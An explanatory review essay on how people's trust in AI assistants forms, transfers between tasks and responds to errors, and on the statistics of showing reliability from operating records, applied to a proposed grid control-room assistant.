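Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if the alternative is worse. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey made the term well known in 2015. In their experiments, participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, on questions such as how well students would do in business school. Participants who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that this happened even when they had seen the model outperform a human forecaster.

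Such a choice can make predictions less accurate. Ahn and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health-related predictions, in which algorithms beat clinicians in 64 studies, did about as well in another 64 and did worse in only eight.

Later results suggest that algorithm aversion is far from universal. In Ahn and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, people relied on the AI more when they learned the real outcomes, even though those outcomes exposed its errors.

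The chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues also fit the theory only in part. Errors reduced the language model's influence far more than the human advisers' influence, as algorithm aversion predicts. But a model that had been right half the time was still at least as persuasive as people with the same record. Participants had stopped giving the model special credit but were far from abandoning it.

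The most direct test of easy errors contradicted the researchers' prediction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and earned $0.50 each time it succeeded.

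Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could be chance.

The bids don't suggest that participants overreacted to errors in general either. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration should have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a fall of 20 cents. Participants had reason to expect worse results because they had to write their own instructions for the tool, but their bids fell by only 6 cents.

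Anthis and colleagues may have found no clear effect because they made the errors easy to understand. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, then a summary of the results, so they could work out where the tool failed. Easy errors lowered participants' opinion of how useful AI was to them more than hard errors did, though their bids hardly changed. In an unplanned analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

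The experiments by Madhavan's group, Müller, and Dreyfuss and Raux still make it likely that errors on easy tasks lower trust more than errors on hard ones. How much more seems to depend on whether people can see a pattern in the failures.

### Explaining why the assistant fails

If a clear pattern in the errors helps, a company could tell its operators why the assistant makes them. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students used an automated aid to decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

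The explanation raised trust and reliance even when the aid's performance didn't justify them. Hearing that "it confuses two substations with similar names" reassures a dispatcher because the error sounds understandable. But the dispatcher also needs an error rate to know whether this happens once a year or twice a shift.

### When errors come early

In the Beta model, trust depends only on the number of successes and failures, not on their order. Several experiments suggest that the order does affect people's trust.

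Mahsan Nourani and colleagues (2020) had people review the output of an image classifier. Its overall accuracy was the same for everyone, but some people saw its errors at the beginning and others at the end. Early errors lowered trust for the rest of the session among people who knew the subject well. Knowledgeable people who saw correct answers first were better at adjusting their trust over time. Novices relied on the classifier too much because they couldn't recognise its errors. Dispatchers are experts at their own routine work, so they are probably the most likely to form a bad first impression.

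First impressions of a system can affect trust for days. Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues (2021) followed 201 people who searched for housing in three sessions over a week, using a recommendation system that gave either accurate or inaccurate advice. Trust developed slowly from session to session, and the first impression strongly influenced it.

Companies may also fail to notice the loss of trust. Munjal Desai and colleagues (2013) measured trust continuously while people operated a robot whose reliability dropped at different times. Early drops lowered trust, but questionnaires at the end of the run didn't show this. A company that surveys its control room dispatchers only at the end of a trial could miss a similar loss.

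Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, studied how trust changes as an automated aid becomes more or less accurate. Their 80 participants judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, with a recommendation from the aid each time. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. All participants learned the right answer after every trial. Those whose aid started out accurate trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust followed the changes in accuracy.

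An earlier experiment without feedback, from the same laboratory, suggests that the aid's starting level matters. Trust fell as the aid improved from 50% to 100%, but rose in a group whose aid started at 70%.

The evidence is mixed. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) also compared rising with falling reliability in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, and found about the same trust in both groups. The colour task is also so artificial that its results may not apply well to how professionals judge an assistant over months. And people don't necessarily trust or follow a good assistant less as they use it. Patricia Kahr and colleagues (2023) had people estimate prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. When the AI was highly accurate, people followed it as much at the end as at the beginning, and the trust they reported rose.

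A bad start has the advantage of making people careful. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long participants in a simulated control task worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed. Failures affected trust, and how far participants let their checking slip, more than correct recommendations did. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, the group that started with an accurate aid did worse as the aid declined, and their results tracked its accuracy more closely than the other group's did, probably because they had kept following it.

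### What current models find difficult

Tasks that are easy for a dispatcher still aren't always easy for the assistant, which makes mistakes on easy tasks more of a problem. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found this in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

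Models tended to do worse on the types of question that people found easier. Across 19 types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Questions about images were the easiest for people and the hardest for models, and errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. A dispatcher in a control room can read a diagram at a glance and might assume that the assistant can too.

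The failures are also hard to predict from similar cases. When one of the better models failed on a group of questions, it usually failed on only one of the four variants. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong but rarely made mistakes on the other three. A dispatcher who tried the assistant on three similar diagrams might see no sign that it would fail on a fourth.

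These figures overstate how often models fail at ordinary simple work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. They also gave a quarter of the questions to people, without measuring how consistent people were. People's individual answers were right 91% of the time, which is below the best models' scores. Dispatchers may therefore lose trust in an assistant that makes fewer mistakes than they do, because it makes mistakes they never would.

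Frequent use soon exposes even a low error rate. Suppose an assistant makes 50 log entries per shift and gets 98% of them right. It will make one error per shift on average, and if errors are independent, only 36% of shifts will be error-free. At 99.9% accuracy, 95% of shifts will be error-free. Frequent use therefore lowers trust in a slightly unreliable assistant as quickly as it builds trust in a reliable one.

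### Choosing the first tasks

A good first task comes up often, so operators get plenty of experience with the assistant. It takes little time to check, so they can find out whether the assistant was right, and it is easy to undo, so mistakes do little damage. The assistant should also have proven reliable at the task, because early mistakes would make a bad first impression. How easy people find a task is a poor guide to whether a current model can do it.

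The table applies the rule to four possible tasks for a grid assistant. The answers are rough judgements and would differ between control rooms.

| Task | Frequent? | Quick to check? | Easy to undo? | Likely to be reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a simulation with the latest forecast | Yes | Yes, by comparing the inputs | Yes | Yes, if the assistant only passes data to the simulator |
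| Copying values from an image of a grid diagram | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, because models often misread images |
| Logging that a line is back in service | Yes | Yes, against the switch positions | Only until someone plans around the entry | Probably, if the data come from a database |
| Summarising the night's alarms for the next shift | Daily | No, because finding an omission means rereading the alarms | Not once the next shift has acted on it | Unknown without testing |

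The simulation is the best choice of the four. Copying values from a diagram looks just as suitable in every column except the last, and a company that chose tasks by how easy they are for people would probably choose the copying task.

Engineers can check reliability before dispatchers see the assistant. They can run it on recorded cases, repeat each case several times with small changes in wording or layout, and count a case as passed only if every answer is right. Kelly and colleagues used this stricter measure, which would reveal weaknesses hidden by an average of 97% on single tries.

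Choosing reliable tasks has a drawback. If the assistant hardly ever fails at first, dispatchers get little practice noticing its errors and may go on trusting it if an update makes it worse. During training, it seems better to show dispatchers the failures found in testing, with the cause and frequency of each, than to let the assistant make simple mistakes in front of them, given how experts react to early errors. Madhavan and colleagues likewise recommended telling operators about an aid's specific limitations. A dispatcher who knows that the assistant misreads overlapping symbols may treat the first such error on shift as a known fault rather than a reason to stop using the assistant.

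## Whether trust carries over from routine to critical tasks

The RTE proposal relies on trust transfer, in which experience with the assistant on one task changes how much a person trusts it on another. It assumes that using the assistant for routine work, such as log entries, will influence how a dispatcher responds when it recommends a switching order in an emergency. Experiments with robots and chatbots suggest that trust does transfer, but only partly, and most easily between tasks that people see as similar.

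### Trust in a robot on different tasks

In *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks*, Soh, Shu and colleagues (2018) measured 32 people's trust in two machines. One was a real robot that used its arm to pick up objects such as a lemon or a glass cup, and also navigated a mock apartment. The other was a self-driving car in virtual reality, which parked and handled junctions. Participants first sorted each machine's 12 tasks by category and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three of the tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two tasks of one kind, and rated the three again.

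Watching the household robot's demonstration changed participants' trust most for tasks in the same category and less for tasks in the other category. Afterward, their trust in a task of the same category differed from their trust in the task they had seen by only 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other category. For example, seeing the robot pick up a bottle made people much more willing to believe it could pick up a can, and slightly more willing to believe it could cross a room.

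Task difficulty also affected how much trust carried over. After seeing the machine succeed at a hard task, participants trusted it almost as much with easier ones, but trust carried over less from an easy task to harder ones. This is a problem for the RTE order, which relies on trust carrying over from easy tasks to hard ones.

In the driving experiment, the gap averaged 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. For the household robot, the text gives 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, which contradicts the stated conclusion. The journal version, by Soh, Xie and colleagues (2020), repeats both figures. But the caption to the graph of these results matches that conclusion, as does the team's summary, *Trust Dynamics and Transfer across Human-Robot Interaction Tasks* (2019). The most likely explanation is that the two household averages were swapped, so the driving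 result is safer to quote.

The gap also measures only the final level of trust, not how much trust changed. Participants probably trusted the machines less with hard tasks before seeing them perform any task. An easy success could therefore have raised trust equally for easy and hard tasks and still left a gap. The result suggests that a dispatcher who has seen only routine successes will trust the assistant less in an emergency than on routine work, but it doesn't show that routine successes fail to build trust in the assistant for critical work.

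The comparison of easy and hard tasks was small, with about eight people in each group. Each participant saw only two demonstrations per machine, nothing depended on their trust, and the researchers avoided catastrophic failures.

### Trust as a function over tasks

The Beta model describes a person's trust with a single average. Soh and colleagues replace this number with a function that gives a value between 0 and 1 for every task. When the machine succeeds or fails at one task, trust changes most for that task and less for others, depending on how similar they are. In the version of the model that follows Bayes' rule, the similarity of tasks *x* and *x′* is

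*k*(*x*, *x′*) = exp(−*d*²),

where *d* is the distance between the two tasks on a sort of mental map, which the researchers fitted to participants' ratings. Similarity is 1 for identical tasks and approaches 0 for very different ones. It is also the share of a change in trust that passes from one task to the other (strictly, on a scale that the model then converts to values between 0 and 1).

The table shows what happens to trust in other tasks after the assistant has been logging lines as back in service. The distances are invented.

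| Other task | Distance from logging | Share of the change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Logging a line as out of service | 0.3 | 91% |
| Summarising the night's alarms | 1.0 | 37% |
| Recommending a planned switching order | 1.5 | 11% |
| Recommending an emergency switching order | 2.0 | 2% |

In this model, repeating a task does not change the share of a change in trust that carries over to another task. A thousand good log entries may make a dispatcher very sure about log entries, but only 2% of that change carries over to emergency switching. With planned switching, the share would be 78% if its distance from emergency switching is 0.5. The kind of routine task may therefore matter more than how often it comes up.

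The distance between two tasks is the same in both directions, so the formula alone can't explain why trust passes more easily from hard tasks to easy ones. Soh and colleagues therefore gave a lower starting value to tasks that people expect to be hard, so success on another task has to make up for that lower start.

To test the idea, the team predicted the ratings of participants whose data the model had not used. Their most flexible version, which adds a small neural network, was off by an average of 0.158 for the household robot and 0.172 for the car, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with one trust value for all tasks was off by 0.182 and 0.208. The improvement is modest, so people's general opinion of a machine probably still explains much of how they rate it.

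The model estimated how similar two tasks were from the words that describe them. For a person who had seen the robot steer around obstacles but fail to pick up a lemon, it sensibly predicted a trust of 0.86 in the robot's ability to go to the table and 0.61 in its ability to pick up a banana. But it also predicted a trust of 0.83 in the robot's ability to navigate to the moon. A dispatcher could make a subtler version of this mistake, because reconnecting a line after maintenance and reconnecting one during a spreading blackout sound like the same job, but the assistant may be good at only one of them.

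### One assistant with three levels of accuracy

Soh's participants watched a machine but never had to rely on it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work on three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI. The researchers had scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day trip and 90% at answering questions about pictures.

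Each job had ten rounds, for 7,200 in total, and the order of the jobs varied at random. In every round, participants either answered the question themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one job started the next job 3 to 4 points more optimistic. Someone who finished a job at 85 would therefore start the next one 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished at 35.

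Part of this could reflect general optimism about AI rather than experience, since some people rate it highly on everything. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started each job about 8 points more optimistic. The lower estimate, 3 points, comes from a model that allows for such stable differences between people.

The random job order provides a better check, because the AI's accuracy on the previous job then can't be a product of the participant's optimism. That accuracy also predicted the starting belief on the next job, as long as the analysis left out participants' own ratings. Experience with one job apparently changed what people expected on another.

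Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over of trust as a bias. They argue that a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task, so trust should not carry over at all. That standard seems too strict. Participants knew nothing about this AI, so finding it very bad at grammar gave them some reason to doubt its travel plans.

How much carry-over is reasonable depends on how strongly assistants' accuracy on routine tasks correlates with their accuracy on critical ones. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 among all the assistants a grid company might buy, and accuracy varies by about the same amount on both kinds of task. An assistant that is 10 points better than average on routine tasks should then be about 3 points better than average on critical tasks, and the participants' carry-over would be about right. It would be a mistake if there were no correlation, and much too small if the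 correlation were 0.8. The three accuracies in the experiment were unrelated by design, but nobody had told the participants.

The other main result, which is harder to excuse, is that participants' ratings moved in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. Before each job, participants said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. From these replies, the researchers worked out how firmly each person held the starting belief and how far Bayes' rule would then move it.

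Slow learning prolongs trust that was wrongly carried over from routine tasks. A dispatcher might enter the first emergencies expecting the assistant to be right 90% of the time, and hold that belief as firmly as if it came from ten observed cases. If the assistant then got two of four emergencies right, Bayes' rule would lower the expectation to 11/14, or 79%. A dispatcher who adjusted half as much would still expect about 84%, and might wait a year for another emergency to learn from.

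Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of results and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher rate of past success raised expectations most when people thought the forecaster was human. A good record on routine tasks may therefore earn an AI assistant less trust than it would earn a new colleague.

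### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about whether a language model that has one ability is likely to have another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

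For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when they would. The predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change expectations about a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to.

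Soh's data contain a hint of the same pattern. One participant doubted that the robot could follow a moving object because it had failed to get around a stationary one, though the overall effect of failures was too uncertain to count as a finding. Dreyfuss and Raux also found that people treat an AI's successes on hard tasks as especially informative. Routine work gives the assistant many chances to fail at easy tasks but few to succeed at hard ones, so it could do more to lower trust in emergencies than to raise it.

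People's inferences are often wrong as well. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, Llama-2, a 2023 model, correctly tracked footballers swapping positions. People who saw this expected it to solve an almost identical problem, but it failed. *Large Language Models* (2024) cites a model that could reliably calculate (9/5)*x* + 32 but not (7/5)*x* + 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the model had probably seen it many times in training.

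Current models rarely get such simple sums wrong, but the tests by Kelly and colleagues show that they can still fail one variant of a question and pass the rest. A model can also explain an idea but fail to apply it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of metaphors, which a model may define correctly but fail to recognise in a text. Similarly, a grid assistant might recite a safety rule perfectly but recommend a switching order that breaks it.

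A more capable model can perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may give it every maths problem. The second model will then make more mistakes than the first, which the user trusts only with arithmetic.

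The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models. Their score is higher when people have high expectations on questions that a model gets right and low expectations on those it gets wrong, and the second part counts for more as mistakes become more serious. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, ranked first when the two parts counted equally, but last when mistakes were so serious that a user would want to be 99% sure the model was right. However, the eight scores at that level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and relied on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, so the ranking is weak evidence.

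The scores are more worrying than the ranking. At the 99% level, they depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. A score near 0.38 means people would have given the model roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions it failed. This was true of all eight models, weak and strong.

Working with an AI doesn't necessarily correct such expectations. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, people tended to overestimate an AI's performance relative to their own, and never fully learned its strengths and weaknesses. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that people also misjudge how an AI makes decisions. Participants predicted the choices an AI would make in economic problems, some of which involved risk, and their predictions were closer to people's choices than to the AI's. A dispatcher might assume that the assistant would accept a small power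 cut to avoid the risk of a large one, because a colleague would.

### How higher stakes change reliance

The experiments so far varied the task but not its stakes. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five chores to do with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages. Trust was lowest (3.10 out of 5) when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, which was also when students most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65 out of 5). Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction.

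Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust task by task, and that they are most cautious when an action is irreversible and visible to others. The study had only one such task, emailing a professor, so something else about that task could explain the result. But an emergency switching order is also irreversible and visible, since it can affect customers at once and neighbouring control rooms will notice it.

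This finding may not conflict with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A student can expect the agent to write a good email and still want to read it before it is sent, because a mistake would be serious. For the same reason, a dispatcher who insists on approving every emergency order may still trust the assistant.

Students also disliked the agent acting without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result a success. An assistant could similarly lose a dispatcher's goodwill by making the right switch without announcing it first.

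Sebastian Hoesterey and Linda Onnasch (2023) separated trust from reliance more directly in *The effect of risk on trust attitude and trust behavior*. Their participants diagnosed problems in virtual reality with help from an automated aid. Some worked at a virtual height, where a mistake could make them fall. The height did not affect how much participants said they trusted the aid. Those whose aid recommended a decision checked it less as it proved reliable, but this decline was much weaker at a height.

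That is encouraging for the RTE proposal because it suggests that a habit of not checking may weaken when people sense danger. But dispatchers face no physical danger at their desks, and in a real emergency they may not have time to check.

People did the opposite in a simulated fire. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room. For half of them, it performed badly on the way, such as by entering the wrong room and circling there. The corridor then filled with artificial smoke, a fire alarm sounded, and the robot offered to show people the way out. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it get lost, although they could have left through the door they came in by.

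The robot's bad record on an easy task should have made people wary of it in the emergency, but it made no visible difference. Participants may have seen the robot as an authority, or assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger. They were also members of the public in an unfamiliar building, and trained operators should know their own exits better. Still, the experiment is a reason not to predict how people will behave in a crisis from how they behave during routine work.

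The two experiments may have had different results because people had more opportunity to check the advice in one than in the other. Hoesterey and Onnasch's participants could look up the information behind the aid's advice, and danger gave them a reason to do so. In the smoke experiment, people faced an alarm and a robot with an illuminated sign, and had little time to think. Dispatchers could face either situation. Higher stakes should lead them to test the assistant's plan in the simulator if an overload is an hour away, but they may just follow the plan if they have two minutes and many alarms are going off.

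### Signs of too little or too much transfer

A dispatcher who trusts the assistant only with routine tasks will ignore its good advice in a crisis, while one who trusts it with everything will accept its bad advice. The two are hard to tell apart during the routine phase because both accept nearly all of the assistant's log entries.

A general survey won't separate them well either. Soh and colleagues also gave participants Muir's questionnaire about their overall trust in the machine. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as those they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks from a different category. A high score after six months of data entry would mostly reflect trust in the assistant's data entry.

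Asking dispatchers about the critical task directly is more useful. A company could ask them how many of the assistant's next 20 emergency recommendations they expect to be right, and compare their answers with the assistant's results on simulated emergencies. But people don't always act on what they say, as the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues showed, so the company also needs to watch what dispatchers do.

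One way to test this is to run emergencies in a training simulator and make some of the assistant's recommendations wrong. Dispatchers should write down their own choice before they see the assistant's. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether they followed the advice or had the same idea. The table shows four invented dispatchers, each given 15 correct recommendations and 5 wrong ones.

| Dispatcher | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Share of all advice accepted | Likely problem |
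|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 20% | Too little trust in emergencies |
| B | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 100% | Too much trust in emergencies |
| C | 14 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 75% | None |
| D | 11 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 75% | Cannot tell good advice from bad |

The assistant is right 75% of the time, and C and D each accept 75% of its advice. A company that looked only at the acceptance rate would judge them equally well calibrated and miss that D accepts four of the five dangerous recommendations.

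The simulator test shows how much dispatchers rely on the assistant in an emergency, but not why. Dispatcher B may have learned to trust it during months of routine work, or may have trusted chatbots since school. To find out, the company could run the same test with dispatchers who have not yet used the assistant. If they accept just as much wrong advice, the routine phase neither caused the overtrust nor reduced it.

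Dispatchers can do a rougher check on themselves by writing down how likely they think the assistant is to be right in an emergency, then doing so again after a few weeks of routine work. If the estimate has risen from 60% to 80% and the assistant hasn't handled or rehearsed an emergency in the meantime, the increase probably comes from the log entries.

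## What success on routine tasks proves about emergencies

Experience with routine tasks changes how much dispatchers trust an assistant in an emergency, but that change isn't necessarily justified. How much trust is justified is partly a statistical question, because the company can calculate what the assistant's work record supports. A long run of good routine work supports strong claims about routine work but only very weak ones about emergencies.

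### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant has done *n* tasks without a failure. It may still fail sometimes, since an assistant with a small failure rate *p* could get through *n* tasks by luck. If each task is an independent trial with the same failure rate, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out how large *p* could plausibly be, statisticians look for the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

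(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if an assistant completes *n* trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound. It isn't the probability that this particular assistant's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what people knew about the assistant beforehand.

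The table applies the exact formula to an assistant that does 100 routine tasks a week and meets four emergencies a year.

| Clean record | Failure rate is below | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 routine tasks | 0.1% | 30 weeks |
| 20 emergencies | 14% | 5 years |
| 300 emergencies | 1% | 75 years |
| 3,000 emergencies | 0.1% | 750 years |

After five years without a failure, the company still can't rule out that the assistant gets one emergency in eight wrong. A single failure among the 20 emergencies would raise the upper bound on its failure rate to about 22%.

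Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe an observer who starts with no opinion about how often a piece of software fails. If the software then runs for some period without failing, the observer should give it a 50:50 chance of getting through another period of the same length. By this reasoning, if an assistant handled emergencies for five years without failing, the observer should give it a 50:50 chance of doing so for another five.

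### Averages that hide the emergencies

A company might hope to do better by counting all the assistant's tasks together. Suppose 1 task in 200 is critical, and the assistant fails 0.1% of routine tasks and 20% of critical ones. Its overall failure rate is

0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 20% ≈ 0.2%,

so it succeeds 99.8% of the time. An assistant that handled every critical task perfectly would score 99.9%, and one that failed every critical task would still score 99.4%. Half of this assistant's failures are on critical tasks, but nobody could tell that from the total.

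The rarer emergencies are, the less they affect the assistant's overall success rate. With 100 routine tasks a week and four emergencies a year, failing a fifth of the emergencies would lower that rate by only 0.015 percentage points.

The company therefore has to keep a separate record for each class of task. Similarly, *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in self-driving cars, estimates a separate probability of failure for each kind of situation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every claim about the reliability of a bank's AI agent should name the classes of action it covers. Under this draft scheme, an agent that fails a minimum safety standard can't get a profile even if its average performance is high.

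Keeping separate records leaves fewer trials in each class. If a company divides its 20 emergencies into five kinds with four of each, the bound rises from 14% for all emergencies together to 53% for each kind. That seems a reason to use few classes, but not to combine emergencies with data entry again.

The record should also show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should carry out its next move. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by not intervening when there is. If the log records only that a failure occurred, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use it cautiously. In a control room, a false overload warning is a nuisance, but a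 missed overload may cause a blackout.

Salako and Muhammad also describe how to find out afterwards whether an intervention was necessary. Engineers use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A grid company could do this by saving the state of the grid before each switching order and replaying it in a simulator without the order. The result would depend on how good the simulator is, but it would give dispatchers some feedback on overloads the assistant may have prevented.

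### The limits of testing

Aircraft engineers faced the same arithmetic problem long before AI assistants existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long it would take to test software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait to 114 years.

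Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the required testing time enough. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

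Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and engineers remove them. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

An assistant that advises a dispatcher doesn't need to be as reliable as flight controls, but emergencies are so rare that a single control room can't even show a failure rate below 1%. Ten companies that pooled their emergencies could collect 300 in seven and a half years. But they would have to assume that the assistant was equally reliable at all ten, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the reliability of the same software can differ considerably between users.

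They suggest one solution, which is to design the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on extreme reliability. Under British guidance for nuclear power at the time, engineers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built, so the plant needed separate protection. Some later writers treated figures like this as a general limit on the reliability anyone can prove. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), say they never proposed such a limit. The reliability a company can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence the company can feasibly collect.

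### Building confidence from past operation

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, offer a more constructive answer. They ask how likely a system is to get through a specified further period without a mishap, which is a more modest goal than proving that its failure rate is extremely low. A company needs to know this likelihood before it allows that period to begin.

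The method starts with the probability, judged before operation, that the system has no dangerous faults. If that probability is 90% and the system then runs for some time without a mishap, the chance that it will run for five times as long without one is at least 94%.

The 94% is a minimum because the method assumes the worst about the remaining 10%. A system with a high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a tiny failure rate would probably get through the next period too. The worst case lies in between. The calculation goes as follows:

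1. In the worst case, a faulty system had about a 69% chance of getting through the first period.
2. By Bayes' rule, the clean record raises the probability that there are no faults from 90% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69), or about 93%.
3. A faulty system would get through five more such periods with a probability of 0.69⁵, or about 16%.
4. The chance of no mishap is therefore 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.16, or about 94%.

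Most of the 94% came from the starting belief, and the clean record added only a few points. Bishop and colleagues say that their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air". After 20 clean emergencies, an observer with no prior opinion gives the next 20 an even chance of being clean, while an assessor who began 82% sure that the assistant had no dangerous faults puts the chance at 95% or more.

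So the assessor needs a good reason for the 82%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests looking at what fraction of similar past systems that passed similar checks really were free of safety faults. Hardly any such history exists for AI assistants in control rooms. A strong belief that software relying on machine learning has no faults may not be credible anyway. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that nobody can expect self-driving software to be fault-free. An assistant built on a language model is surely no better in this respect.

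Bishop and colleagues suggest two approaches for such cases. The assessor can start from a belief that the failure rate is very low instead of zero, which works for short periods, or the engineers can add a safety monitor simple enough to check thoroughly. In a control room, this monitor might be a small program that blocks any switching order that would push a line past its limit. An assessor might reasonably be 90% sure of that program but much less sure of the assistant.

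The method also depends on several assumptions:

- Mishaps on different tasks are independent and equally likely.
- Neither the system nor the way people use it changes.
- Future tasks come from the same mix as past ones.
- There has been no mishap so far. A single one destroys the confidence that the method provides.

A record of several whole years can meet the assumption about the mix if it includes emergencies. A routine phase like the one the RTE researchers recommend keeps the assistant away from emergencies, so the mix changes, and the assumption fails, on the day it first helps with one. The record from that phase contains no emergencies, so *n* is zero for them and the rule of three gives no bound on the assistant's failure rate in emergencies.

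### When the record no longer applies

The company might argue that an assistant this good at routine work will be about as good in emergencies. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how to allow for the possibility that such an argument is wrong. If the claim is true with probability *P*, the failure rate is *q*ₗ when it is true, and the rate could be as high as *q*ₕ when it is false, then the chance of failure on the next task is at most

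*P* × *q*ₗ + (1 − *P*) × *q*ₕ.

In one example, engineers are 99% sure that a system fails once in a billion demands, but it might fail once in a thousand if they are wrong. The overall chance of failure on each demand is therefore about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than the engineers' estimate.

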